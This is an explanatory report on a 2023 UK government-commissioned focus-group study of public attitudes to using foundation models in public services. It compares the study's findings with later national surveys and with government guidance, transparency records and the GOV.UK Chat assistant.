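# The UK government's study of public views on foundation models in public services

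## Who ran the study, whom it asked and what they knew

Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public perceptions of foundation models* (2023) examines how people in the UK reacted to the idea of government using artificial intelligence (AI) models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), commissioned the study and published it on 13 September 2023. The evidence comes from six focus groups, with no survey.

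A foundation model is an AI model, trained on very large amounts of data, that can perform many different tasks. A developer trains it once, at great expense, and other organisations adapt it to their own purposes, so one office may use it to summarise medical records and another to draft letters. A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that reads and writes text. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. OpenAI's DALL-E, which makes pictures from written descriptions, is also a foundation model. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in 2021, and two years later few people outside the field used it.

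### The commissioning unit

The CDEI, set up in 2018, ordered the study. The CDEI's official summary, *Public perceptions towards the use of foundation models in the public sector*, describes the subject as of general interest to the unit and to other DSIT teams, at a time when several departments were becoming interested in the models. The study was therefore not a consultation on any particular service.

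The unit changed its name on 6 February 2024, nearly five months after publication, so the study now often appears under the later name. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2024) said the new name better described its mission, which is to develop tools and techniques that help the public and private sectors adopt AI responsibly. That mission gives it a practical interest in learning what would make people accept the technology. The study's recommendations reflect that interest, since they cover how government should talk about foundation models as well as where it should use them.

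The renamed unit lasted less than a year. In January 2025, DSIT divided the unit's staff among other teams, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Work on responsible AI in the public sector went to an enlarged Government Digital Service, and work on AI assurance (ways of checking that AI systems do what their makers promise) went to a new AI Opportunities Unit. The people who studied public attitudes joined DSIT's Digital Inclusion team.

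### Six groups of about seven people

Thinks Insight & Strategy held the groups online between 31 May and 5 June 2023. Each lasted two hours and had about seven participants, for a total of roughly 42 people. Four of the groups were defined by age and social grade. Social grade is a British classification by occupation, in which ABC1 covers broadly professional and office jobs and C2DE covers manual jobs and people out of work.

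| Group | Who took part |
|---|---|
| 1 | General public, aged 18–39, ABC1 |
| 2 | General public, aged 18–39, C2DE |
| 3 | General public, aged 40 and over, ABC1 |
| 4 | General public, aged 40 and over, C2DE |
| 5 | Early adopters or "lay experts", who all said they had used LLMs and felt confident explaining them |
| 6 | Public sector workers, including healthcare professionals and education staff |

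Within each group the researchers sought a mix of gender, ethnicity and UK region. Participants heard an explanation of foundation models and saw how they work in practice, then discussed seven use cases, ranging from medical research to a benefits call centre. The published report does not include the explanation, so readers cannot tell how much of it covered the models' strengths and how much covered their errors. This omission matters because the explanation was the first account of foundation models that most participants had heard, and the openness the researchers recorded came after it.

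Focus groups are good at bringing out people's reasons. Public sector workers, for example, worried less than the other participants about AI taking jobs. They explained that they saw their services as short of staff, so their own jobs felt safe, and that they were under enough pressure at work to welcome anything that saved time. A survey might have picked up the lower level of worry but missed the explanation, unless its designers had thought to offer staff shortages as an answer. Focus groups also show which considerations people weigh against each other and what words they choose themselves.

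The finding about public sector workers also shows the method's limits, because it comes from one group of about seven people who heard one another speak. The conversation might have gone differently with other recruits or one more forceful participant. One participant in the older C2DE group began a comment with "Echoing what everyone else has said", and we cannot tell from a transcript whether that person would have held the same view alone. Comparisons by age or class have the same weakness, because there was only one group for each combination of the two.

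The study also cannot support percentages. Even a random sample of 42 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points in either direction, and a random sample of seven about 37. These participants were not randomly chosen. About a sixth of them had qualified by saying that they could explain LLMs, whereas YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, a poll from later in 2023, found that 7% of Britons claimed a "great deal" of understanding of what AI is. The online format also excluded people who seldom or never use the internet. They may well be warier, since the unit's separate national tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found more concern about data security and the impact of AI among digitally disengaged people than among the wider online population.

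Thinks Insight & Strategy respected these limits by giving no counts in its report. It used words such as "most", "some" and "a small number", which is normal in qualitative research but leaves readers unable to tell whether thirty people shared a view or fifteen did. The key findings describe what "participants" thought, but the discussion of the use cases strays from the limits by often referring to "the public" instead, which attributes the openness of 42 people to the whole country. The CDEI summary keeps to "participants" when it reports what the groups thought, and "the public" in the full report is better read the same way.

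### What participants knew and how they first reacted

No participants except a few of the lay experts had heard the term "foundation model". Many knew of ChatGPT, and fewer knew of DALL-E. The ABC1 participants, the public sector workers and the lay experts were much more aware of such products than the C2DE participants were. People had mostly heard about them from the news, friends or social media, especially TikTok.

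Six months after ChatGPT's release, participants who had tried the models had generally done so for "a bit of fun". One in the older C2DE group compared ChatGPT to a new toy. Some of the lay experts, however, had used it for coding at work or for research towards a university degree.

After hearing the explanation, participants named benefits without prompting, mainly speed. A member of the younger ABC1 group liked the idea of AI writing the minutes of a meeting, because the person who usually took them could do something more important. Others thought the models could summarise complicated material much better than a human could. Some participants' openness to the technology was closer to resignation, or at least to a sense that it was coming whatever anyone thought.

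People in all the groups also called the models "scary". They seem to have used the word for several fairly ordinary fears, as they talked about what would happen to jobs and skills, students cheating on tests, and people gradually coming to rely too much on machines. One person in the older C2DE group wondered whether artists and poets should be concerned, and found it all interesting "but also a bit scary".

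Participants did not volunteer human extinction as a fear, even though a public warning about it had appeared the day before the first group met. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months earlier, an open letter had called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Some participants mentioned press coverage of a "researchers letter", which could have meant either document, and some knew the idea of extinction from AI from science fiction films. According to Thinks Insight & Strategy, they did not fear this themselves.

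National polling from the period supports this finding more firmly than 42 focus group participants could alone. In 2023, YouGov found that AI was far more likely to make Britons think of everyday matters such as jobs and society (50%) than of risks to humanity's survival. The figures had barely changed since May, just before the focus groups took place.

### How far the starting point has moved

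Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* reported that by the end of 2025, 90% of British adults had heard of tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, as had 77% of those aged 65 and over. The estimate is reasonably solid. Verian's *Artificial intelligence January 2026* (2026) explains that the firm invited 5,803 members of its panel, received 1,427 responses and weighted them to match the population on characteristics including age, education, region and past vote. However, the question named products, so the result is not evidence that the term "foundation model" is widely known.

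Use has grown too, although pollsters define it differently. In DSIT's 2025/26 survey, 59% of adults had used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) in the previous three months. In December 2025, 34% of UK adults told YouGov they used AI frequently and 37% said they never did. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons were using it every week by autumn 2026.

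An earlier poll suggests how quickly AI use has grown. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding on a daily basis*, which appears to date from 2025, found that 26% used AI weekly for personal or leisure reasons and 18% for work or study. Many people will have belonged to both groups, but even with no overlap the total would be 44%, which is below the later figure of one half. This comparison assumes that respondents understood "AI" in much the same way each time.

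YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* reports that people also use AI on the job, "although not to do very much", as its headline puts it. Of the workers who use it, 44% said they used it to transcribe or summarise meetings, roughly what the participant who disliked minute-taking had hoped for in 2023.

Greater familiarity with AI has not made people less worried about it. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026, after a week of public warnings about the technology. The autumn article on weekly use found that privacy and trust were among people's main concerns. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London who co-wrote the research behind King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, said that people are becoming more concerned about AI and that even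 the heaviest users are ambivalent. Participants in the focus groups had also been ambivalent, calling the models useful and scary in the same discussion.

People's worries about AI have changed less than the number of people using it. In June 2026 the ONS, the UK's official statistics agency, asked adults in Great Britain about AI's possible harms. The most common concern was difficulty in telling whether news or information is fake (81%), followed by the use of personal data without consent (77%) and a greater chance of experiencing cybercrime (63%). Forty-one percent thought AI could have no positive impact on their own lives. In the Verian poll, 71% were concerned about people becoming dependent on AI, which participants had described as a slippery slope two and a half years before.

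In December 2025, 75% of Britons told YouGov they were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. That figure is not directly comparable with the 2023 study's findings, because YouGov asked about the threat directly, while the study's moderators were listening for what people raised by themselves. People also expressed alarm when asked directly at around the time of the study. In YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival*, which seems to date from 2023, 64% of Britons wanted the government to draw up realistic contingency plans against threats from robots and AI. That was 20 points more than a year earlier, and about as many as wanted plans for meteorites.

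## Which uses people accepted, and why

Thinks Insight & Strategy found little opposition in principle to any of the seven use cases, provided the models were reliable, but participants were much more comfortable with some than with others. The report uses "comfort" to mean how willing participants were to see a use go ahead, which the researchers judged from the discussions. The researchers also rated the benefits and risks that participants saw in each use, and its relevance to participants' lives. The table lists the uses in order of comfort, from highest to lowest.

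| Use case | Perceived benefit | Perceived risk | Personal relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing healthcare research and development | High | Low | Medium |
| Improving policymaking for towns and cities | Medium to high | Low | Medium to low |
| Assisting doctors' decision making | High | Medium to high | High |
| Assisting teachers to mark homework | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Improving government communications | Medium | Medium | Medium (for local information) to low |
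| Speeding up the drafting of ministerial documents | Medium to low | Medium (higher for briefings, lower for standard contracts) | Low |
| Assisting social security call centre staff | Medium to low | High | High (for people in the social security system) |

### What people liked and where they drew the line

Participants were most accepting of healthcare research because its best outcome, a cure for a disease, was bigger than anything the other uses could offer. They thought a model might find patterns in data that humans would miss, and one remembered a recent headline about AI helping to develop a drug against antibiotic-resistant bacteria. They struggled to imagine a worse outcome than wasted resources, since they assumed scientists would test whatever the model produced and discard its mistakes. A small number worried that large drug companies would profit while charities and smaller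 firms could not afford the computing power. Participants wanted the model to remain a tool for experts, whose jobs might change but should not disappear.

To help plan towns and cities, the model would combine large amounts of population data. Participants saw this as numerical work that was beyond a person's ability and needed no emotional understanding. They hoped it would speed up a field they considered bureaucratic, and they liked that policymakers would still make the decisions. They had doubts about the data, which would be "deidentified", or stripped of details that point to individuals. Some did not know what the word meant or how such data differed from what planners already use.

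People liked the idea of doctors using a dashboard that summarised a patient's history, both in emergencies and at routine appointments, and some had already seen doctors use Google during a consultation. They did not want a model to suggest a diagnosis or treatment, because the wrong medication could directly harm someone and a model cannot see or feel a symptom. Healthcare workers held similar views. One who writes discharge notes wanted a model to pull the material together, leaving more time for patients. Another thought overworked staff and models could catch each other's mistakes, and some wanted a trial period first.

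Participants thought using a model to help with marking would save teachers time, especially with large classes, and help them spot plagiarism. Some also liked the idea of a marker without favourites. But participants feared that teachers would get to know their pupils less well and gradually lose the ability to mark, and that pupils appealing against a grade would not know who was responsible for it. They preferred a model that highlighted the key parts of a piece of work to one that decided the grade, and some would have limited it to scientific subjects with right and wrong answers. The unit later ran a deliberative study of AI in education.

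Participants similarly accepted some tasks but not others in the two uses inside government. For public communications, they were happy for a model to reformat content a team had already agreed, or to tailor it to a region or audience. They were uneasy about a model generating a campaign itself, since the result might be inaccurate or offensive. For ministerial documents, they accepted using a model for standard contracts, which follow a template, but not for briefings, which may contain sensitive information and require political judgement. They also worried that civil servants who stopped writing briefings would become worse at checking them. One participant who writes briefings for a local authority would use a model only for a first draft.

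Participants found the call centre use least acceptable. A model would advise staff as they dealt with social security claimants, and participants immediately thought of the customer service chatbots that had misunderstood them. A mistake could mean wrongly telling someone that they would receive no benefits that month. People also feared that staff would stop learning the job, and some thought the model might repeat biases in earlier decisions about claims. Participants were less opposed when they considered that the model might detect fraud, which they thought staff could not do themselves.

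In most of these cases, people accepted a model that rearranged existing material, such as patient notes or agreed text, and resisted one that had to judge a person or a political situation. Fraud detection is an exception. People accepted it even though flagging a claim as suspicious means judging someone, and a false accusation could seriously harm that person.

### Does the harm from an error explain the order?

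According to the report, people were most comfortable with uses where an inaccurate output would do the least harm. This explains the two highest-ranked uses and the lowest, but not those in between. Assisting doctors ranks third despite a medium to high risk, while drafting ministerial documents ranks sixth with a medium risk. If people had judged by risk alone, assisting doctors would have ranked sixth, ahead of only the call centre.

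Elsewhere in the report, Thinks Insight & Strategy attributes the top two places to a trade-off between public good and risk. Extending that trade-off to all seven uses gives a much better fit. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, with halves for the ratings in between, subtracting risk from benefit gives 0.5 for assisting doctors (3 − 2.5) and −0.5 for ministerial documents (1.5 − 2). From the top of the table to the bottom, the results are 2, 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5 and −1.5. This matches the report's order, with one tie between homework and government communications.

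This is our own arithmetic on the researchers' verbal ratings, not a measurement. We have no reason to think the step from low to medium is the same size as the step from medium to high. The researchers produced both the ratings and the order, so the match between them shows only that their account is consistent. The match doesn't depend on giving benefit and risk equal weight. It holds as long as risk counts for more than a third as much as benefit and less than twice as much. If risk counts for more than twice as much, assisting doctors falls below marking homework.

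Personal relevance does little to explain the order. The researchers rated it high for both doctors, which came third, and the call centre, which came last. People cared more about the outcome in both cases, which could make them either keener or more worried.

Participants also seem to have considered benefits to a whole town but harms to one resident at a time. The CDEI summary lists data for policymaking among the uses that directly benefit the public, yet the full report says that errors in policymaking would affect the public only indirectly. A member of the younger ABC1 group reasoned that a small effect on traffic flow would not matter much, whereas a call about welfare benefits could matter a great deal to the caller. But a bad road scheme can inconvenience thousands of people for years, even if it is hard to think of any one of them as a victim.

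That participant referred to the call centre as "the last scenario", so the group had evidently discussed it just before town planning, which may have seemed safer by comparison. Varying the order between groups would have reduced any such effect, but Thinks Insight & Strategy does not say whether it did this.

Familiarity with similar products probably influenced people too, although the researchers did not rate it. Anti-plagiarism software at universities made the marking tool seem less strange, while bad experiences with chatbots counted against the call centre before anyone had considered how the proposed system would work.

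### Benefits to the public, and benefits people could picture

Participants valued benefits to the public more than benefits to officials. They could see that a model would save time for civil servants who write campaigns and briefings, but they thought only the civil servants would notice. One person in the younger ABC1 group did not think a minister's taste in writing style was a good enough reason to have a computer do the drafting. Participants did not find the benefits of a more efficient public sector relevant to themselves, although a department that works faster may serve the public better or cost less.

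Participants also preferred concrete benefits to "efficiency". They found saving time compelling when they knew what it would lead to, such as doctors spending longer with patients or new medicines arriving sooner. They were unsure what civil servants would do with the time saved on ministerial documents. One education worker doubted that using AI to mark homework would save any time, because a teacher who had to enter the homework, set the objectives and review the result might as well do the marking.

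With only seven examples, these two preferences are hard to separate, because the uses with the most vivid gains were mostly those that helped the public. National data suggest that people recognise efficiency as a benefit. DSIT (2026) surveyed 30,698 UK adults between November 2025 and March 2026, and 45% said AI benefits society by freeing up people's time, while 40% named greater efficiency in workplaces. Among those aged 75 to 84, however, the most common answer was better diagnosis and treatment (39%). The survey did not measure how much any of these benefits would count in favour of a particular government service.

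An experiment in the CDEI's tracker survey comes closer to testing that. In August 2023, about two months after the focus groups, 4,225 people each saw five pairs of imagined AI systems and chose the one they preferred in each. Every description combined an application, a benefit and a risk. *Public attitudes to data and AI* reports that the application accounted for 61% to 64% of the influence on people's choices, the risk for about 24% and the benefit for 13% to 15%.

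The benefits in the experiment were general claims, such as that AI could be faster or more accurate than the alternatives, and none of them made much difference. This fits the focus groups' lack of interest in efficiency for its own sake. Another explanation, given in the survey report, is that people may already have assumed that a system for detecting cancer would be fast and accurate. Much of the appeal of such a system is the benefit of finding cancer, which the experiment counted under the application, so the low percentage does not mean that people ignored benefits.

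Detecting cancer from an X-ray was the most popular use in the experiment, consistent with the focus groups' enthusiasm for medical research. People were less willing to accept AI for marking homework or assessing whether someone would fail to repay a loan, although the focus groups had placed homework marking between the uses they liked most and least. Wording may explain some of this difference, since the experiment described AI marking the work itself, while the focus groups discussed AI assisting a teacher.

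### How the order compares with later surveys

Later national surveys have not repeated the seven use cases, but one covers separate applications in some detail. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, published *How do people feel about AI?* in March 2025. The report presents a survey by the institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) ran the fieldwork from 25 October to 24 November 2024. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that 3,513 of the 5,650 people invited from its randomly recruited panel took part (62%). The 222 who answered by phone included people who do not use the internet, whom the online focus groups could not have reached.

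Respondents rated how beneficial and how concerning they found each of eight uses. The institutes then subtracted each person's concern rating from their benefit rating, giving a net score between −3 and +3. This resembles the calculation above, but it uses people's actual answers.

People were very positive about using AI to assess the risk of cancer from a scan, which 86% thought beneficial and which had an average net score of 1.34. This support did not extend to all health uses. Only 36% thought mental health chatbots were beneficial, and their net score was −0.56. Robotic care assistants scored −0.07, although 55% thought them beneficial. The most common concern about both was the loss of human interaction, and the focus groups had also insisted on a human touch in medicine.

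The cancer result does not clearly contradict the participants who did not want a model to suggest diagnoses, because the questions were too different. Reading a scan is a narrow technical task, whereas participants were imagining a model that would advise a doctor on diagnosis or medication. People can also think a tool is beneficial and still want limits on it, and 64% of the survey's respondents worried that professionals would rely too heavily on the cancer tool. The survey had no question about medical research, the use the focus groups liked most.

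Facial recognition in policing is harder to reconcile with the idea that people are more comfortable when an error would do less harm. In the survey, 54% were concerned that it could lead to false accusations, which harm people directly and personally. Even so, 91% thought it beneficial, and its net score was 1.17. Respondents also saw a concrete benefit, with 89% expecting it to make finding wanted criminals and missing people faster and easier.

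In the survey, only 47% thought it beneficial to use AI to assess eligibility for benefits, and 59% were concerned, up from 44% in the 2022/23 survey. The Ada Lovelace Institute advises caution about such comparisons because the two samples differed, and the earlier one did not cover Northern Ireland. The leading concerns, each chosen by 60%, were overreliance on the technology and its failure to account for individual differences. Focus group participants who discussed the call centre tool had raised very similar objections. But the survey asked about assessing eligibility, which is a bigger role than advising staff during a call, so its percentages don't measure how many people would oppose the call centre tool.

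Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, the 42nd British Social Attitudes report, analysed the same 3,513 responses by political outlook, so their chapter is not independent confirmation. It shows that some uses divide people more than others. The most left-wing and most right-wing thirds of respondents had almost the same net scores on cancer risk (1.3 and 1.4). Welfare eligibility had the widest gap of the eight uses, with the left scoring −0.6 and the right +0.2. The left was also more worried about inaccurate welfare assessments (43% against 28%) and about discrimination in them (23% against 8%).

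These results suggest a weakness in the focus groups' verdict on the call centre, because Thinks Insight & Strategy did not list political views among its recruitment criteria. A few more right-wing participants might have made the discussion of social security more favourable to the model, though they would probably have had little effect on the discussion of medical research. But political outlook and personal characteristics together explained only about 9% of the variation in welfare scores. People on lower incomes, who are more likely to need benefits, had lower net scores for the welfare use even after Sippy and colleagues controlled for politics, age and education.

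NatCen discussed public opinion on the use of AI in healthcare, welfare and policing in its podcast *Attitudes to... AI* on 28 September 2026. The accompanying British Social Attitudes report on AI was still the 2025 chapter, so its figures describe opinion in late 2024.

More recently, in June 2026, the ONS asked 3,510 adults in Great Britain which tasks they would trust AI to carry out. Customer service and support was chosen by 27%, scientific research by 25% and decision-making in government by 4%, while 32% would not trust it with any. Customer service came top, whereas a social security call centre came last in 2023. But the ONS category includes shops and phone companies, where a wrong answer is usually less serious than a lost benefit payment, and even so almost three-quarters of people did not choose it. The 4% for government decisions is compatible with the focus groups' support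 for AI in town planning, because the ONS asked about AI carrying out the task, while the focus group participants expected policymakers to still make the decisions.

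## The conditions people set: accuracy, human review and accountability

Participants accepted the seven uses on five conditions. Thinks Insight & Strategy often discusses the conditions together, but government could meet one while failing another.

| Condition | What it requires | Example from the discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate output | The model is right often enough to be worth using | Correct advice about a benefits claim |
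| Human review | A person checks the output before anyone uses it | Final sign-off on a publicity campaign |
| Human accountability | A named person answers for the decision and can explain it | A teacher who can defend a grade on appeal |
| Openness about data and use | Government discloses where it uses AI, what data goes in and how the data leads to the output | "Declaring where AI has been applied" |
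| Safeguards against over-reliance | Staff keep the skills to do the work and to judge the model's output | Civil servants who still know how to write a briefing |

Review and accountability are particularly easy to confuse, but one can exist without the other. A junior official may check every letter a model drafts without being accountable for mistakes, and a minister may be accountable for a chatbot whose replies no official reads before they go out.

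Accuracy mattered most to participants, who thought their other worries could be overcome if the outputs were reliable. They didn't set a figure for how reliable a model had to be. Thinks Insight & Strategy recommended uses where accuracy "can be guaranteed", or at least where government can limit the effects of errors. Nobody can guarantee that an LLM will always be right, so in practice government has to limit the effects of its errors.

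Most participants also thought of bias as a problem of accuracy, which developers could solve by cleaning the data and making it more representative. These fixes would help with missing or mistaken records, but not with accurate records of unfair decisions.

### Why participants wanted a person to answer

The participants' case for human accountability has four steps:

1. Whoever answers for a decision must be able to explain it.
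2. A foundation model cannot explain why it produced its output.
3. A model therefore cannot answer for a decision.
4. Someone has to, so it must be a person.

The case for requiring an explanation is strongest when a decision affects one person. A claimant who loses a payment, for example, needs to know why in order to appeal. But accountability also means accepting blame and putting things right, which people can do without knowing the cause, as when a manufacturer refunds a faulty kettle before finding the fault.

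An LLM will usually give fluent reasons for an answer if a user asks for them, but it generates those reasons in the same way as the answer, so they may not describe how the model reached it. Some simpler AI tools are easier to follow, such as a scoring system that adds up a few published weights. An official can also sometimes justify an LLM's answer without knowing how the model works. For example, if an LLM tells a parent that they qualify for free childcare, the official can look up the rules.

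The final step of this argument works only if the person has independent reasons for the decision. If a model cannot explain its output, an official who just passes it on cannot explain it either, and so cannot answer for the decision by the participants' own standard. A call centre worker who reads out a model's advice can only report what was on the screen, whereas a doctor who has read the notes behind a summary can defend a treatment. Accountability therefore depends on a proper review by someone who knows the work well enough to challenge the model's output.

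Participants were less likely to bring up the lack of explanations without prompting, and it concerned them mainly when the model was wrong. They thought it made errors worse because staff wouldn't know what had gone wrong or how to fix it. But a benefits claimant needs to be given reasons even when the decision is right, because reading them may be the only way to discover that a refusal is wrong. A scientist has less need of reasons, because a model's wrong suggestion will fail in the laboratory.

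Some participants seem to have wanted a person in charge no matter how accurate the models became. One in the older C2DE group said, "I want my doctor to be my doctor." Another in that group wanted a firm limit on AI's role, with the model assisting and people deciding.

### The cost of checking

The education worker's doubt that AI would save time on marking applies to other tasks too. The time a model saves is the time the job takes by hand, minus the time needed to set up the task, check the output and correct it. If a teacher can mark an essay in ten minutes, and needs nine to enter it and review the model's mark, the model saves one minute.

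The healthcare worker who writes discharge notes already checked them after writing, so a model could take over much of the writing without adding a new task. A thorough check might still take longer than expected, because someone has to go back to the original records to find what the model left out of a summary.

Making a model more accurate doesn't reduce the checking needed as much as it reduces the errors. If one output in ten is wrong and nobody knows which, a reviewer has to read all ten to be sure of finding it. Someone who has found nothing wrong in the first nine may also read the tenth less carefully. Officials could check only a sample of outputs when mistakes matter little, but participants wanted human review most when mistakes directly affect individuals.

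Relying on a model may also weaken the skills people need to check its output. Participants worried more about people losing skills than about people losing jobs. They described a cycle in which professionals hand over routine work, forget how to do it, become less able to question the model and so rely on it more. One person in the younger ABC1 group hoped that people "at the bottom of the chain" were drafting ministerial documents, because they needed the experience.

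Departments could save time by giving foundation models the dull work that staff would most like to give up, but doing that work may be how staff learn to review it. Participants wanted safeguards, but Thinks Insight & Strategy did not record any specific ones. A department could have trainees do some of the work unaided, or plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, although both would use up some of the time saved. Focus group participants expected skills to decline, but their expectations are not evidence of how quickly this would happen or in which jobs.

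### Why public sector workers worried less

Public sector workers were less concerned about both jobs and skills. Some mentioned staff shortages, pressure at work, and earlier changes in technology that had given them more time with patients or students. One participant who thought AI would be beneficial worked for NHS 111, the telephone and online service for urgent medical advice, where a computer already made basic decisions about whether callers should see a doctor or go to an emergency department. Other participants had objected to AI making such decisions, so familiarity may have made them seem ordinary to this worker.

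Their reasons addressed the fear of losing jobs better than the fear of losing skills. A shortage of nurses makes a nurse's job more secure, but it doesn't keep the nurse in practice at a task a model has taken over. Staff under pressure also have less time to check a model's work.

Later research found similar attitudes in a wider range of services. *Understanding public sector workers' views on the use of AI technology* (Vanson, 2025) describes interviews and focus groups that NatCen held in 2024 with workers in education, health, social security and public safety. The workers were generally positive about AI if there was a sound case for it, careful oversight and data protection. They suggested using it to summarise notes, produce reports and answer simple questions, but wanted people to keep work that required professional judgement, risk assessment or empathy. They were cautious about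 using AI where it might make errors or miss the complexities of a case.

The ONS commissioned that research to supplement a survey of how public sector workers spend their time. The focus on productivity probably encouraged people to think about time savings, as work pressures had in 2023. Vanson does not report whether the workers feared for their jobs, so the research supports the earlier group's conditions more clearly than it supports that group's lack of worry about their jobs.

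### Worry about accuracy and trust in chatbots

Concern about accuracy is also widespread nationally. In DSIT's survey of 30,698 adults, 74% named inaccurate information as a risk of AI. Privacy and security came next (69%), followed by the spread of false or misleading information (64%), job losses (63%) and intentionally misleading images or videos (62%). People's ability to think creatively or critically concerned 57%. Only 3% had no concerns.

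The sample is strong because DSIT selected addresses at random and offered a paper questionnaire, which let it reach people who were not online. However, only an estimated 21% of adults at those addresses responded. The five-point gap between accuracy and privacy is too large to attribute to chance in a survey of this size. But people could choose as many risks as they liked, so the results measure how common each worry was, not how strongly people felt about it. DSIT also asked about AI in general, while the focus groups judged particular public services.

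Two of the survey results fit the focus groups less well. Privacy was nearly as common a concern as accuracy in the survey but a lesser theme in the 2023 focus groups, perhaps because people choose more worries from a list than they think of unprompted. Job losses also came ahead of damage to thinking in the survey, whereas focus group participants had worried more about skills than jobs. This second comparison is loose, because a civil servant forgetting how to write a briefing is a narrower problem than the whole population thinking less critically.

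Doubts about accuracy were not the main reason people gave for avoiding AI either. Among online respondents who had not used generative AI in the previous three months, 44% preferred to do things without it, 33% were worried about privacy or security and 31% thought it might not be accurate.

A report from the Oxford Internet Institute, also published in July 2026, seems to conflict with these concerns. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that most trusted the accuracy of information from LLMs at least somewhat. The share was 63% for elections, 67% for health, 69% for legal matters, 70% for climate change and 71% for public services. Each person answered questions on two of six topics, so the public services result comes from roughly 650 people.

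These respondents were unusually familiar with the technology. They belonged to Prolific, an online platform whose members volunteer for studies, and 92.7% had used an LLM. About 68% of the sample used one at least weekly. In DSIT's survey, about 44% of adults used generative AI weekly (roughly three-quarters of the 59% who had used it recently). Weekly use was also the strongest predictor of trust. Regular users had 3.4 times the odds of trusting LLM information about public services, after Enock and Margetts controlled for age, gender, education and politics.

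Those odds imply that about 79% of weekly users and 53% of everyone else trusted the information. On a rough estimate, overall trust would fall from 71% to about 65% if 44% of people were weekly users instead of 68%. Heavy use alone therefore does not explain why a majority trusted the information. The true figure could still be lower, because the two surveys defined use differently and Prolific members may be unusual in other ways.

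Differences between the questions explain more of the apparent conflict. Only 23.5% trusted LLM information about public services "very much", and people who trust a source somewhat may still see inaccuracy as a risk. Respondents trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than LLMs on this subject. In the Oxford sample, 77% felt enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots and 70% were worried about their risks, so at least 47% must have felt both.

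People also have much less chance to correct a model's mistakes when a public service uses the model than when they ask a chatbot themselves. Someone who asks ChatGPT about school admissions can check the answer with the council before acting on it, but a person calling about a lost benefit payment may not know that a model is advising the official.

### What government has promised and done

Official guidance now addresses several of the participants' conditions. In February 2025, the government published the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, which sets ten principles for public bodies (UK Government, 2025). It states that AI is not guaranteed to be accurate, that staff must have a way of testing it, and that people must validate any high-risk decision it has influenced. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, formerly the CDEI, was one of many contributors, but its involvement does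 not show that the focus groups influenced the guidance.

The playbook makes an exception for chatbots, because nobody can review each reply in real time. Instead, staff must test the product fully before launch, check it regularly afterwards and let users report problems for a person to review. The playbook's principle on skills covers learning to use, build and manage AI, but not staying in practice at the work the AI takes over, which was the participants' concern.

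The ten principles are clearer about review than about who is accountable for the result. Under the Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI*, people remain responsible for decisions in public services, and the guidance separately requires meaningful human review where AI could affect individuals. Those responsible should also be able to understand the outputs, which partly closes the gap in the participants' argument.

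The government has made slower progress on openness. Since February 2024, departments have had to publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for describing the algorithmic tools they use. By January 2025 there were only 33 records, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). The committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, concluded in March 2025 that slow progress was jeopardising public trust. DSIT agreed that departments should publish more.

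It asked DSIT for an update on compliance within six months. The inquiry's official page, UK Parliament's *Use of AI in Government* (2024), lists government responses in July and September 2025 and a further letter from DSIT in November.

The number of records had risen to 59 by May (Data in Government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025). In November, the DSIT minister Ian Murray gave the total as "over 36" in a written parliamentary answer (*Public Sector*, 2025), but that figure was probably out of date. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an undated, unofficial collection, contains 136 records from 73 public bodies. These totals don't measure how fully departments are complying, because that depends on how many tools they use. In February 2026, Murray described the mandatory rollout as still under way (*Government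 Departments*, 2026).

In the November answer, Murray also said that the records, together with other measures such as sharing open-source code, enable government to explain decisions driven by AI. A record can describe a tool's purpose, risks and human oversight, but it cannot explain why the tool produced a particular claimant's result. Participants had that kind of explanation in mind when they talked about accountability.

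Participants also wanted to know when government was using AI. The playbook requires public bodies to label automated replies. Computer Weekly reported that DSIT's most senior official, Sarah Munby, told MPs in January 2025 that government needed to be clear where it had used AI in letters and emails to citizens. In the DSIT survey, 78% agreed that legislation was needed to improve transparency about how AI systems are developed.

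### GOV.UK Chat and agents

GOV.UK Chat, the government's AI assistant, answers the public's questions using guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. It runs on Claude, a family of LLMs from the American company Anthropic. The focus groups did not consider this kind of use, because members of the public did not ask a model questions themselves in any of the seven uses from 2023.

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance, and many of the answers that failed were incomplete. The developers put accuracy ahead of speed, accepting an average wait of 10.7 seconds even though users were more satisfied with faster replies.

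The assistant became available in the GOV.UK app in March 2026 and officially launched on 14 May. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reported that by then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, and that it had performed as well as in the latest pilot. If about one answer in ten fell short, roughly 1,500 answers may have been incomplete or mistaken. The most popular subjects were tax, driving and benefits, and participants had feared that the call centre tool would make errors about benefits.

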